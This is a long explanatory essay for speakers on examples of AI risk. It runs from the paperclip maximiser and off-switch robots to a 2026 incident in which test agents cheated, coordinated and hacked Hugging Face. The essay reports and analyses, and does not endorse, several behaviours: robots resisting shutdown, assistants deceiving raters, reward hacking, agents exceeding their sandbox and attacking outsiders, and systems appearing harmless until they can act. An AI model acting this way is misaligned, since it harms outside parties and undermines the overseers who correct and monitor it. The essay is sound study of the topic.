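The original coffee robot reasons differently because it treats being switched off by its owner like being struck by lightning. It assumes a 10 percent chance of shutdown that is unrelated to whether fetching the coffee is a good idea, so it learns nothing when someone reaches for the switch. Even if it were about to walk over a baby, it would treat its owner's attempt to stop it only as a threat to fetching the coffee.

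But people make mistakes, and the more they make, the less reason the robot has to wait. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 − *e*, which is better than acting at once as long as the human is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. If the robot is instead 95 percent sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − *e*, so it will overrule anyone who is wrong more than 5 percent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also describes this weakness, in which a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain about what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

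Sometimes the robot ought to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a machine that learns more about us will become more certain of what we want, and may come to regard adults as we regard toddlers. Russell told the TED host that the robot would become more certain only as it became more correct, but that depends on the robot interpreting the evidence properly.

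The remedy also assumes that designers can give the robot the goal of doing what is best for people. If training can produce a goal that nobody chose, it could produce a robot that knows what its owner wants and fetches coffee anyway. A speaker can therefore use the off-switch game to show that researchers are working on the problem, but that doesn't show the problem is solved. In slides from 2020, Russell said that improving a machine of the old kind makes the outcome worse, and he hoped that improving one that is uncertain about our preferences would make the outcome better.

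### A cauldron, two strawberries and a cup of tea

Other speakers have invented examples about household tasks, and three of these examples address people's responses to the coffee robot.

LeCun's first reason is that the robot has nothing to protect once it has done its job. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, used Mickey Mouse's cauldron from *Fantasia* to explain why a machine may keep working on a task that seems finished. Like the agent that keeps recounting its ten paperclips, a broom that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise will fetch another bucket to raise its certainty that the cauldron is full from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, even though this adds only 0.0009 to its expected score.

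Filling a cauldron is at least a job that somebody might want done, and many people have seen the film. The example also suggests an obvious fix, which is to give the broom a small penalty for each bucket. If the penalty is 0.001, the last bucket is no longer worth fetching. But as with the coffee robot, the designers have to think of everything the penalty should cover, because a broom penalized only for its own buckets could make more brooms to carry the rest.

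Yudkowsky's strawberry task is aimed at people who would keep a machine safe by giving it only small jobs. He asks how we could get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, without causing a catastrophe. The request is limited, but nobody today knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell. An AI that could do it would have to be extraordinarily good at biology, so a small job may still require a dangerous machine. Speakers should not confuse this task with a story of Elon Musk's, which Wilks (2019) quotes from a *Wired* article, in which a strawberry-picking AI wipes out humanity to turn the planet into a strawberry farm. Musk's story is a version of the paperclip example, because his AI maximises strawberries.

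Rob Miles, who made the videos about a stamp-collecting machine, also tells a story about a robot that makes tea. On its way to the kitchen, the robot is about to crush a baby, and it fights off its owner, who is trying to press the stop button. An obvious fix is to reward the robot as much for being stopped as for making the tea, but Miles points out that it would then immediately press the button itself instead of making tea. If both outcomes are worth 1 and the robot has a 95 percent chance of making the tea, pressing the button guarantees a reward of 1, while trying to make tea has an expected reward of 0.95.

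Setting the reward for being stopped at exactly 0.95 would make the robot indifferent, but then it would have no reason to keep the button working either. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and others had earlier reached a similar limit when they tried adjusting a robot's goal. They could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

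These examples are more useful in a conversation, when someone has just proposed the fix they rule out, than as an introduction. A listener who hasn't thought of rewarding the robot for being stopped doesn't need to hear why that fails, and the strawberry example makes little sense until someone explains why the strawberries have to be identical.

### What each story conveys

The stories of Midas and the coffee robot are easier to accept than the paperclip maximiser, partly because their disasters are much smaller. Midas ruins his own household and the robot tasers some people in a café, so neither story explains how everyone might die.

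| | Paperclips | King Midas | Coffee robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Yes, though listeners may not see where it came from | Yes, very clearly, but it looks like the king's own fault | Only partly. Fetching coffee is sensible, but the robot cares about nothing else |
| Gain of resources | Yes. The machine takes whatever it can turn into paperclips | No. The golden touch makes no plans | No. The robot only needs to stay on |
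| Resistance to shutdown | Yes, if the speaker mentions it | No. In Ovid, a god cancels the wish | Yes. This is the point of the story |
| Scale of harm | Everyone on Earth, then parts of space | The king and his household | Anyone who might interfere with the coffee |

Russell told the stories of King Midas and the coffee robot in less than two minutes total at TED, so a speaker who has time for the paperclip maximiser probably has time for both. The stories explain how a machine could have the wrong goal and why it might not let us correct it. To explain how this could cause extinction, the speaker still has to say why a machine would seek much more than a cup of coffee and how it would succeed.

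## Are realistic goals more convincing?

Other writers have kept the catastrophe but given the machine a job that a company might pay for. A listener who laughs at a planet of paperclips may take a marketing robot or a cancer drug more seriously. Jeff Kaufman's complaint in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* suggests testing an example by looking for the point where a listener would say "but why would you ..." or "but why wouldn't you just ...". Listeners who raise the first objection doubt that anyone would build such a machine. Those who raise the second accept that someone might build it, but doubt that its builders would fail to prevent the harm. A realistic goal can remove the first doubt, but the second is harder to remove.

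### Turry and the marketing notes

Tim Urban told the story of Turry on his blog, Wait But Why, in 2015. *Quote of the Day* (2026) reprints his opening assurance that no AI will turn evil as it does in films. Turry is a robot arm that Robotica, a 15-person company, is training to write "We love our customers" by hand, because people are more likely to open marketing mail that looks handwritten. It photographs each note, compares it with thousands of samples and rates it good or bad. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, while becoming more accurate and efficient.

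Turry gets better at improving itself, learns to talk, and asks for examples of casual English. The easiest way to provide them is to connect Turry to the internet, but company rules forbid this for any AI that teaches itself. Robotica's competitors are close behind, so the engineers connect it for an hour anyway. A month later everyone on Earth dies within a day, and Turry covers the planet with mile-high stacks of notes.

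In *Wait But Why*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Guan (2015) called Urban's series a "perfect primer for the layperson". The institute already took the risk seriously, so its praise doesn't show what laypeople thought.

It is obvious why a company would want Turry. Urban also deals with some of the safeguards a listener might suggest. Robotica has a rule against connecting the robot to the internet, but breaks it for a commercial reason and disconnects the robot afterwards. This is easier to believe than Bostrom's unexplained programming mistake. But a listener can still ask why anyone would let a handwriting machine redesign itself, or how an hour online enabled it to poison the whole world.

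A listener can also ask why the engineers didn't tell Turry to stop at a thousand notes. Robotica's business plan explains only why someone built the robot. Turry's goal is as unlimited as the paperclip maximiser's, and the catastrophe would have happened the same way if Robotica had sold paperclips.

### A drug that prevents cancer by killing people

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, used a more valuable goal than making paperclips in an early article that Kaufman quotes. A pharmaceutical company's algorithms become so good at designing drugs that people can no longer usefully supervise them. The company gives them the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer, and they design a drug that prevents it effectively. Several years later, when almost everyone has taken the drug, a molecular clock inside it releases a poison. The algorithms had found that the best way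 to prevent cancer was to kill people before they were old enough to develop it, and had included the helpful ingredient so that people would take the poison.

The measure could improve without any patient being better off. Suppose half the population is young and gets one new case of cancer a year per 1,000 people, while the other half is old and gets ten. The overall rate is 5.5. If everyone died before reaching old age, the rate would fall by 82 percent, to 1, and killing everyone would reduce the number of cases to zero.

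A company might well choose this goal, since doctors do track the incidence of cancer. But a listener could ask why the company wouldn't have chemists examine the drug or test it on volunteers first. The speaker could answer that the chemists might not understand what they were looking at, and that a poison that takes years to act could pass a shorter trial. Both answers require an AI that predicts the checks and designs the drug to pass them. The speaker then has to explain machine deception as well as the bad measure.

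Kaufman's list includes a gentler medical example, in which researchers ask a machine for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. One plan is to rent computers and search through possible remedies, and another is to build large numbers of robotic laboratories, which would work quickly but damage the biosphere. This example is much easier to believe, but the researchers see the plan before anyone carries it out, so a listener will ask why they wouldn't just reject it.

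Preventing cancer is also a more distracting example than making paperclips, because some listeners will want to discuss drug companies instead. A medicine that almost everyone takes and that secretly kills them also sounds like a rumour about vaccines. A speaker could encourage that rumour, or lose listeners who are tired of hearing it. Kaufman later heard that 80,000 Hours might replace the example.

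### Buying a television

Holden Karnofsky uses a much more ordinary task in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Someone asks an AI assistant to buy a great television for a great price. The assistant can use a web browser and spend a limited amount of money. It chooses what emails to send, calls to make and code to write much as a chess program chooses moves. Some effective options are dishonest, such as lying to a seller or breaking into a shop's computer.

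Karnofsky raises the objection that if assistants sent deceptive emails whenever people wanted a television, AI companies would probably notice and stop them. He answers that companies can correct only the behavior they detect. An assistant that deceives people without getting caught still gets a good rating, so the corrections may teach it to deceive more skillfully.

He shows how this could happen even in a simple question-and-answer test. Suppose the rater is right about 95 questions out of 100 and marks down any answer that contradicts their beliefs. An AI that always tells the truth gets 95 good ratings, while one that works out what the rater believes and repeats it gets 100, so training favours repeating the rater's beliefs over telling the truth.

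This gives the speaker a reply to "why wouldn't you just correct it?", which neither Turry nor the cancer drug does. Karnofsky assumes for simplicity that developers take no special measures against the problem, so a listener can fairly ask whether real measures would work. The speaker still has to explain why an assistant that lies about televisions might one day try to take control of the world. Karnofsky's explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that more power would help with almost any aim.

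### Feeds that maximise clicks

Stuart Russell often uses the example of social media, which his audience may have on their phones. Social media companies reward programs for showing people posts they click on, using clicks as a proxy for what users value. A program can get more clicks by learning what people like. In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that it can also get more clicks by changing people, because people with predictable tastes are easier to please.

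Whether showing a user more extreme posts raises the program's score depends on the period over which clicks are counted. Imagine a user who clicks on ten posts a day. If the program shows her more extreme posts, she clicks on only eight a day for 20 days, then gets used to them and clicks on 15. The program loses 40 clicks at first but then gains five a day, so it makes up the loss in another eight days. A program built to maximize clicks over a year, rather than just today's, could therefore show her the extreme posts without having any political opinions or wish to harm her.

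Listeners readily understand why a company would want its feed to get more clicks. They may ask why the company doesn't just rank posts differently. It could, but it might lose money, which at least leads to a useful conversation about incentives. However, a feed can't stop its owner from rewriting it, so listeners may decide that ordinary regulation would deal with AI too.

The claim that feeds change people's views needs its own evidence. In January 2020, Slate Star Codex cited a study which found that social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism. People who used online media more were, if anything, less likely to support it, although this correlation might reflect differences in age or education. Studies of YouTube had found that its recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and might even do the opposite. But they covered only the recommendation program then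 in use, and some people thought earlier versions had been much worse.

That evidence is more than six years old, and companies have since changed how they rank posts, so it can't establish how feeds affect people in 2026. A speaker can safely say that companies reward programs for clicks and that clicks aren't the same as what people value. But a speaker who says that feeds have radicalised the public needs recent studies to support that claim.

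The Slate Star Codex reviewer thought that Russell's approach worked partly because the media had already convinced readers that algorithms were dangerous. He worried that people who warn about AI would lose credibility if some of those fears turned out to be wrong. He compared this to weather forecasting. Runaway global warming might conceivably boil the world in a century, but anyone who says San Francisco will be hot tomorrow can be proved wrong tomorrow. A weak claim about the present can be harder to defend than an extreme one about the distant future.

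The reviewer also doubted that the public punishes people for being wrong, and suggested that the approach might have no disadvantages. A commenter disagreed, saying that speakers should give the evidence that convinced them so that listeners can weigh it against everything else they know. This is good advice for people who worry about superintelligence but talk about Facebook because it is easier.

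### The boat that did not finish the race

The boat race example has the advantage of being real. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an AI they had trained to play the computer game *CoastRunners*. Human players try to finish a boat race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the AI found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

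DeepMind (2020) explained the mistake. Developers often reward an AI for steps towards a goal because it learns faster that way than if it is rewarded only at the end. But these rewards can change which strategy earns the most. If each target is worth ten points, the boat earns 30 every time it circles past three targets, and it can keep circling until the game ends.

The designers could have rewarded progress instead, for example by giving the boat a point for each metre it moved towards the finish and deducting a point for each metre it moved away. Circling the lagoon would then earn no net points, because each lap would end where it began.

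People can't easily object that no one would make this mistake, because competent researchers made it, understandably, by using the score that came with the game. A listener can ask why they didn't reward the boat for finishing, and they could have, once they had seen the problem. OpenAI also suggested having the AI imitate human players, asking people to rate its behavior, or training it on many racing games so that it learned what races are usually for. Clark and Amodei warned that these remedies could fail too. An AI that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

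The boat example's weakness is its small scale. OpenAI called the boat's behavior "harmless and amusing". The boat has no plans for the world outside the game and doesn't resist being turned off. To connect it to extinction, a speaker has to argue that people will make similar mistakes with far more capable machines, that these machines will act in the real world, and that people will notice the mistakes too late or be unable to correct them. The boat is good evidence that a measure can differ from what its designers want, but not for those further claims. A skeptic could even cite it as reassurance, since the researchers saw what was wrong and wrote about it.

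### Catastrophes with no single villain

In both the Turry and cancer drug examples, a single machine secretly outwits everyone. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought a real catastrophe would probably look different, and he described two other ways people might lose control.

In one of Christiano's scenarios, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expects that AI systems judged on such figures would eventually hide failures, suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies would increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators. At first people would notice and choose better measures. But as the system became harder to understand, they would need AI to help them choose, and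 would have to judge that AI by another measure. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, and for a while they really would be getting richer.

In Christiano's other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to do well on any test its developers set, because doing well gets it more responsibility. It would make itself useful and look harmless until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster left people too vulnerable to recover if many systems failed at once. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce systems like this.

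Readers of Christiano's account are unlikely to ask why anyone would do such a thing, since governments and companies already rely on imperfect figures. It is harder to explain why people wouldn't just go back to the old way. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, the system could stop them from going back, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose it.

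In a reply to Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that a slow decline would last long. He thought that people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to fix problems such as click-maximising feeds, and that people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose almost all control.

Shulman also thought Christiano's wording misled readers about how bad the outcome would be. He cited a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews wrote that the first scenario involved human irrelevance but not exactly extinction. Matthews also took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people, whereas Christiano had meant it to include control of the military. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the ending and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he did not want to emphasise robot armies, because people who picture them tend to look for ways to stop machines from killing,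 which he considers the easier part of choosing a goal.

One article can't show how often readers make this mistake. But Matthews was a professional journalist writing specifically about Christiano's ideas, and he still understood the disaster to be milder than Christiano meant. People who hear the paperclip story are unlikely to make the same mistake, because everyone in it clearly dies.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" that does end in extinction, but here too no single machine is responsible. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies begin trading mainly with each other. They make goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that they are harming consumers,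 and even their own boards can't tell whether they still serve people. By the time everyone realises that the companies don't, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

Critch answers "why would you hand over the company?" by saying that your competitors have already done so. In one version of the story, governments can't shut the companies down without starting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. But a listener might ask why an AI working for a company's shareholders would let them run out of oxygen. One possible answer is that boards trying to keep up let the AI consult them less and less, because consultation takes time, and the AI drifts away from what they want. Even so, it would have to drift a long way to let its owners suffocate.

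### Companies as paperclip maximisers

Two science fiction writers think that companies already behave like a machine with one destructive goal. Charles Stross has described corporations as AIs in slow motion. Ted Chiang made the comparison in a December 2017 BuzzFeed essay, which opened with Elon Musk's story of an AI that picks strawberries (New Savanna, *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses*, 2022). Chiang replied that the strawberry picker grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, which is what every technology startup wishes it could do (Salon, 2017). He wrote that we are already surrounded by machines that lack insight, and "we just call them corporations".

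The comparison passes Kaufman's test, since nobody doubts that people would set up a company to make money. It also explains how an organisation can do harm that nobody in it intends. But companies need living customers and workers, and some workers refuse orders or talk to journalists. A machine that could do everything for itself would not have these limits. A listener who likes business may also take the comparison as an attack on capitalism and defend it, while one who dislikes business may conclude that the problem is capitalism and not AI.

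Chiang himself wanted to make people less worried about superintelligence. He thought Silicon Valley had imagined a monster in its own image. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that a resemblance can't show that something will never exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that they will never exist. The reply is right, but it also means that the resemblance is no evidence that a dangerous AI is coming, so a speaker who borrows Chiang's comparison needs a separate argument for that.

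### More detail, less probability

Urban's story is easier to picture than Bostrom's because he explains what the company sells, why it breaks its rule and what the engineers smell before they die. These details can make a story feel more likely, but each one is another thing that has to happen for the story to come true. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought that an imaginary woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

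Suppose, generously, that each of three steps in Turry's story has a 70 percent chance of happening if the steps before it have happened.

| What has to happen | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|
| A company builds a handwriting robot that can improve itself | 0.70 |
| It breaks its own rule and connects the robot to the internet | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| An hour online is enough for the robot to escape its control | 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34 |

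Each step is more likely than not, but the whole story has only about a 34 percent chance of coming true. The paperclip story has fewer steps, but one of them, somebody building a machine with that goal, is so unlikely that the whole story is unlikely too. Christiano wrote more generally in *What failure looks like* that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely".

This arithmetic can also mislead people in the other direction. A skeptic can divide almost any future event into ten steps, give each a 90 percent chance, and conclude that the event has only a 35 percent chance of happening. But that is the probability of only one route to the event, and there may be others. If there were four mutually exclusive ways to lose control of AI, each with a 5 percent chance, the total risk would be 20 percent, even though each story would probably be false.

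Critch wrote his story with this problem in mind. In the first version, managers are the first to hand over their jobs. In the second, engineers are, and in the third, banks automate themselves to keep up. A fourth version starts with a digital currency and takes about two years. Competition pushes people out in every version, so a listener who finds one step implausible hasn't refuted the warning. Critch compared the process to friends walking to a restaurant. They will probably get there whoever is in front, and if one wanders off, the others carry on.

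Wei Dai, another reader of Christiano's post, worried that a single vivid story could stick in readers' minds until they believed it was the main or only thing that could go wrong. Telling several versions addresses that worry too. But Critch was writing for researchers, who might read four versions of the same catastrophe. A speaker on the radio has time for one, and has to say plainly which parts of it could be different.

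## Does the example still fit the AI of 2026?

When Bostrom told the paperclip story in 2003, people who thought about superintelligence mostly imagined programmers designing a machine's goal and building it in. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, which instead start by learning from enormous amounts of human writing. Someone who asks one for recipes and help with a tax form may reasonably wonder what it has in common with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

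### How a language model learns

Developers train these models in roughly three stages:

1. The model practises predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people have written. To do this well, it has to pick up a great deal about how people reason and what they want.
2. Developers train it to act as a helpful assistant. People rate its answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that they would rate highly.
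3. The model works on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as mathematics problems. Training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

Nobody writes down a final goal at any stage. Training changes the model a little at a time, and whatever it ends up pursuing results from a huge number of these changes. The first stage gives the best reason to think the paperclip example is out of date, and the third gives the best reason to think it isn't.

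### A machine that learned from people

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein based their objection on the first stage. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argued that a model that learns by imitating people will probably pick up roughly human goals along with human reasoning, and they thought chatbots' behavior in conversation supported this. The classic warnings, they argued, instead treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people.

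Salib and Goldstein also doubted that language models maximize anything. The models had become much better at reasoning without showing any such tendency, and Salib and Goldstein found it hard to imagine one "neurotically counting and recounting" its paperclips, like the machine that is never sure it has made ten. They also cited J. Dmitri Gallow, who in 2024 found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought it a great exaggeration to say that it makes catastrophe the default. Salib himself had argued that a rational AI might choose not to build a more powerful successor because, like people building AI, it could not be sure that its creation would share its goals.

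The objection applies most strongly to the arbitrary goal. The orthogonality thesis is only that a highly intelligent machine could want paperclips, so it still holds, but a speaker can no longer suggest that a machine trained on human writing is as likely to want paperclips as anything else. Imitating people does much less to remove the reasons for gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, because people have those reasons too. Human writing also includes many accounts of people cheating, hoarding and fighting for their lives, which a model could imitate.

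Salib and Goldstein agree that humanlike machines could be dangerous. They point out that humans themselves fight wars over scarce resources. They expect people and AIs to compete too, and think that whether they cooperate or fight will depend on what each side expects the other to do. As a first step, they would give sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits. These rights might appeal to a machine that wants many of the things people want. But a paperclip maximiser would keep a contract only until it was strong enough to take the metal it needed, so a listener who pictures that machine will find the proposal absurd.

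Salib and Goldstein were also less confident about newer models. Training a model to get correct answers resembles how AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games, learned strategies that people sometimes can't understand. Imitation may have pushed the first language models towards human goals, but Salib and Goldstein warned that models trained to get correct answers "may swerve back in the other direction".

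### One plus one

In *The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander called the paperclip story "something of a whipping boy" among people who work on AI safety. He thought some of the criticism was fair, but some came from a belief that language models had made the worry obsolete.

He repeated a reply from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario he helped write. The reply was that early chatbots answered one question at a time, but companies wanted agents that could finish long jobs, so they would train models on whether the models succeeded. A model trained this way might come to pursue success at its current task, the actions that had brought success before, and abilities that help with almost any task. Pursuing such abilities is instrumental convergence again.

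Alexander's best example, given in a footnote, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add one and one while answering about 5 percent of unrelated questions, apparently because training had somehow rewarded it for using a calculator. Nobody asked for these sums or had any use for them. A speaker could use this real case to explain briefly how training can produce pointless behavior. But it shows only a habit. Nothing suggests that the model planned ahead to do more sums, or would have objected if someone had taken the calculator away.

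Others think the example shouldn't be judged against today's models. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that a different type of AI will replace them, one that pursues its goals ruthlessly and doesn't care whether even its own programmers live or die. If so, the good behavior of current chatbots is not reassuring. But a speaker who makes this argument is asking the audience to fear a machine that nobody has built, which is why the paperclip story is hard to believe.

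### What Yudkowsky and Soares say now

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply their warning to any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). They think these techniques produce machines with alien motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written by someone about to start work at Anthropic, is more hopeful than they are about managing such motives but shares their alarm at the idea of having to try.

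Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the case more briefly in *The Problem*, an essay for newcomers that both men reviewed. Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025) say that developers grow AIs instead of designing them. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compared designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. People understand the principle, but not exactly how the resulting networks do what they do.

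OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, also says that these systems are grown more than designed, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026). He calls training large models an experimental process whose results sometimes surprise the people doing it.

Bensinger and colleagues disagree with the most popular reading of the paperclip story, that the danger lies in a badly worded wish. They consider inner misalignment a more basic problem, and compare it to summoning a demon that may not do what you say. They think developers are "extremely far" from being able to make wishes at all.

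That sounds odd to anyone whose chatbot has just done what they asked. The essay's answer is that training shapes what a model does without making it care, and it illustrates this and other points with things that exist:

| Illustration | What it helps to explain | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A trainer teaches a tiger not to eat him | Good behavior is not the same as caring about someone | A tiger is a hungry predator, so the audience has a villain again |
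| Evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, and they invented junk food | Training for one thing can produce a desire for another | Evolution is much more random than AI training, as the essay concedes |
| Stockfish, a chess program, captures pieces to win | A machine can be relentless without hating anyone | Winning is exactly what its designers wanted |
| Builders pay no attention to the crabgrass on a construction site | Indifference can be deadly | Builders don't explain where a machine's goal would come from |

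The essay repeats Yudkowsky's old line about the AI using your atoms for something else, but doesn't say what. It argues that guessing is hopeless, just as nobody watching early evolution could have predicted creatures that prefer their ice cream frozen and enjoy slapstick.

MIRI's approach avoids two problems with paperclips, since nobody will laugh at the goal or mistake it for a forecast. But the paperclip maximiser combines a strange goal, a relentless plan and indifference to people in one character, while MIRI uses a tiger, a chess program and some crabgrass, which the audience has to put together. Someone who hears all three may find it harder to tell a friend what the danger is.

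### Seven hundred agents and a test

Since the summer of 2026, speakers have been able to cite a real event instead of an imaginary machine. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to attack anyone. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got into dozens of Hugging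 Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible, though their writers hadn't realised it. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

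Most of the agents had already got the answers by cheating. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Alexander and others had assumed in July that the agents were trying to steal the answers. OpenAI's scorer never checked how the agents had found their answers, and the attack did not improve their scores.

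This is surprisingly close to the recounting that Salib and Goldstein found so hard to imagine a year earlier. The agents already had what they had been sent to get, but they broke into another company because they weren't sure it would count. The resemblance isn't exact, because the agents had a specific, mistaken reason for doubt.

### How much like paperclips?

The incident shares the main features of the paperclip story: pursuing a narrow aim harmed outsiders, and nobody needed to hate them. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will collect such resources, but an agent that abandons its own task doesn't fit the idea of a maximiser well.

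The agents were also less single-minded than the machine in the story. Some refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Others vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. A writer who uses this case doesn't have to explain how the agents gained access to the real world, as they would with the paperclip maximiser, but the harm was limited. Nobody died, and OpenAI stopped the tests once it noticed what was happening.

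People disagree about what caused the attack, much as they disagree about what goes wrong in the paperclip example. Miessler (2026) thought the agents had done what they were told. In his view, they were told to pass the test but missed the unspoken condition that they shouldn't do anything they weren't supposed to. This is the same explanation as the foolish order in the paperclip example. His article, *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*, was published the day after OpenAI admitted its part, and he considered the incident fairly benign.

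The August reports make that explanation less convincing, because agents often did recognise the condition. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then restated its goal. A model's written reasoning may not fully reveal what drives its behaviour. Still, these cases are a better answer to Pinker's objection about stupid geniuses than any thought experiment, because the agents could state the rule they were breaking.

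OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training unintentionally reinforced this behavior, which may have made the later attack more likely.

But instructions also mattered. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. If that had applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would have been left. The real number cannot be worked out this way, because agents drew each other into the attack, but a speaker who says that better instructions make no difference would be wrong about this case.

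Scoring can train a model to cheat. Suppose an agent faces an impossible task. Giving up scores 0, while cheating works one time in twenty, for an average score of 0.05. Training will favour cheating, even though the developers would much rather the agent gave up.

OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping. If stopping earned 0.2 and passing earned 1, cheating would be worth trying only if it worked more than one time in five. But an honest agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a difficult task would also score higher on average by stopping. Preventing that would require knowing which tasks were impossible, and the people who wrote this test did not know.

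The evidence has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though it said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the team said it had noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI is the only source for the information about its own training.

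### A true story can mislead too

The Hugging Face incident passes most of Kaufman's test. Listeners have no reason to doubt that a company would build such agents, because OpenAI did. If they ask why OpenAI didn't just watch the agents, a speaker can explain that it had a monitoring system but wasn't using it on these tests. The company believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

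That detail helps skeptics as much as campaigners. LeCun could say that engineers had left out safeguards, had an accident and then added them, as he expected. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Both can accept every fact in the reports, because they disagree about whether more capable agents will also make mistakes that people can catch.

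People can also retell a real event badly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations", with acts of self-sacrifice. Professor Ann Dooms called this framing anthropomorphic and a clever way to get attention, on the website of VUB, a university in Brussels. An explainer website, also called *The Hugging Face Incident*, says that 700 AI agents "committed a felony", and that three considered warning humans but none did.

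The last point is memorable and fairly summarizes what investigators found, but it encourages people to judge the agents as a gang of criminals who should have confessed. Bostrom's choice of paperclips kept criminal motives out of the story. A speaker who uses the real incident has to keep them out by explaining what the agents were trying to do, and a scoring system is much harder to explain on the radio than a paperclip.

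### From a hacked company to extinction

Even a perfect account of the incident ends with a hacked company, and the audience will want to know how that could lead to extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had just given up his job over the danger, admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. He did tell CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI development doesn't look very different from *The Terminator*, a comparison that many of his allies have avoided for years.

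Journalists don't have an agreed story either. The Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times lists nuclear war, bioweapons, runaway AI and a takeover of the internet. The researchers it cites on bioweapons expected humans to plan and carry out the attack, so that scenario doesn't involve a machine with the wrong goal. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the companies' doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking".

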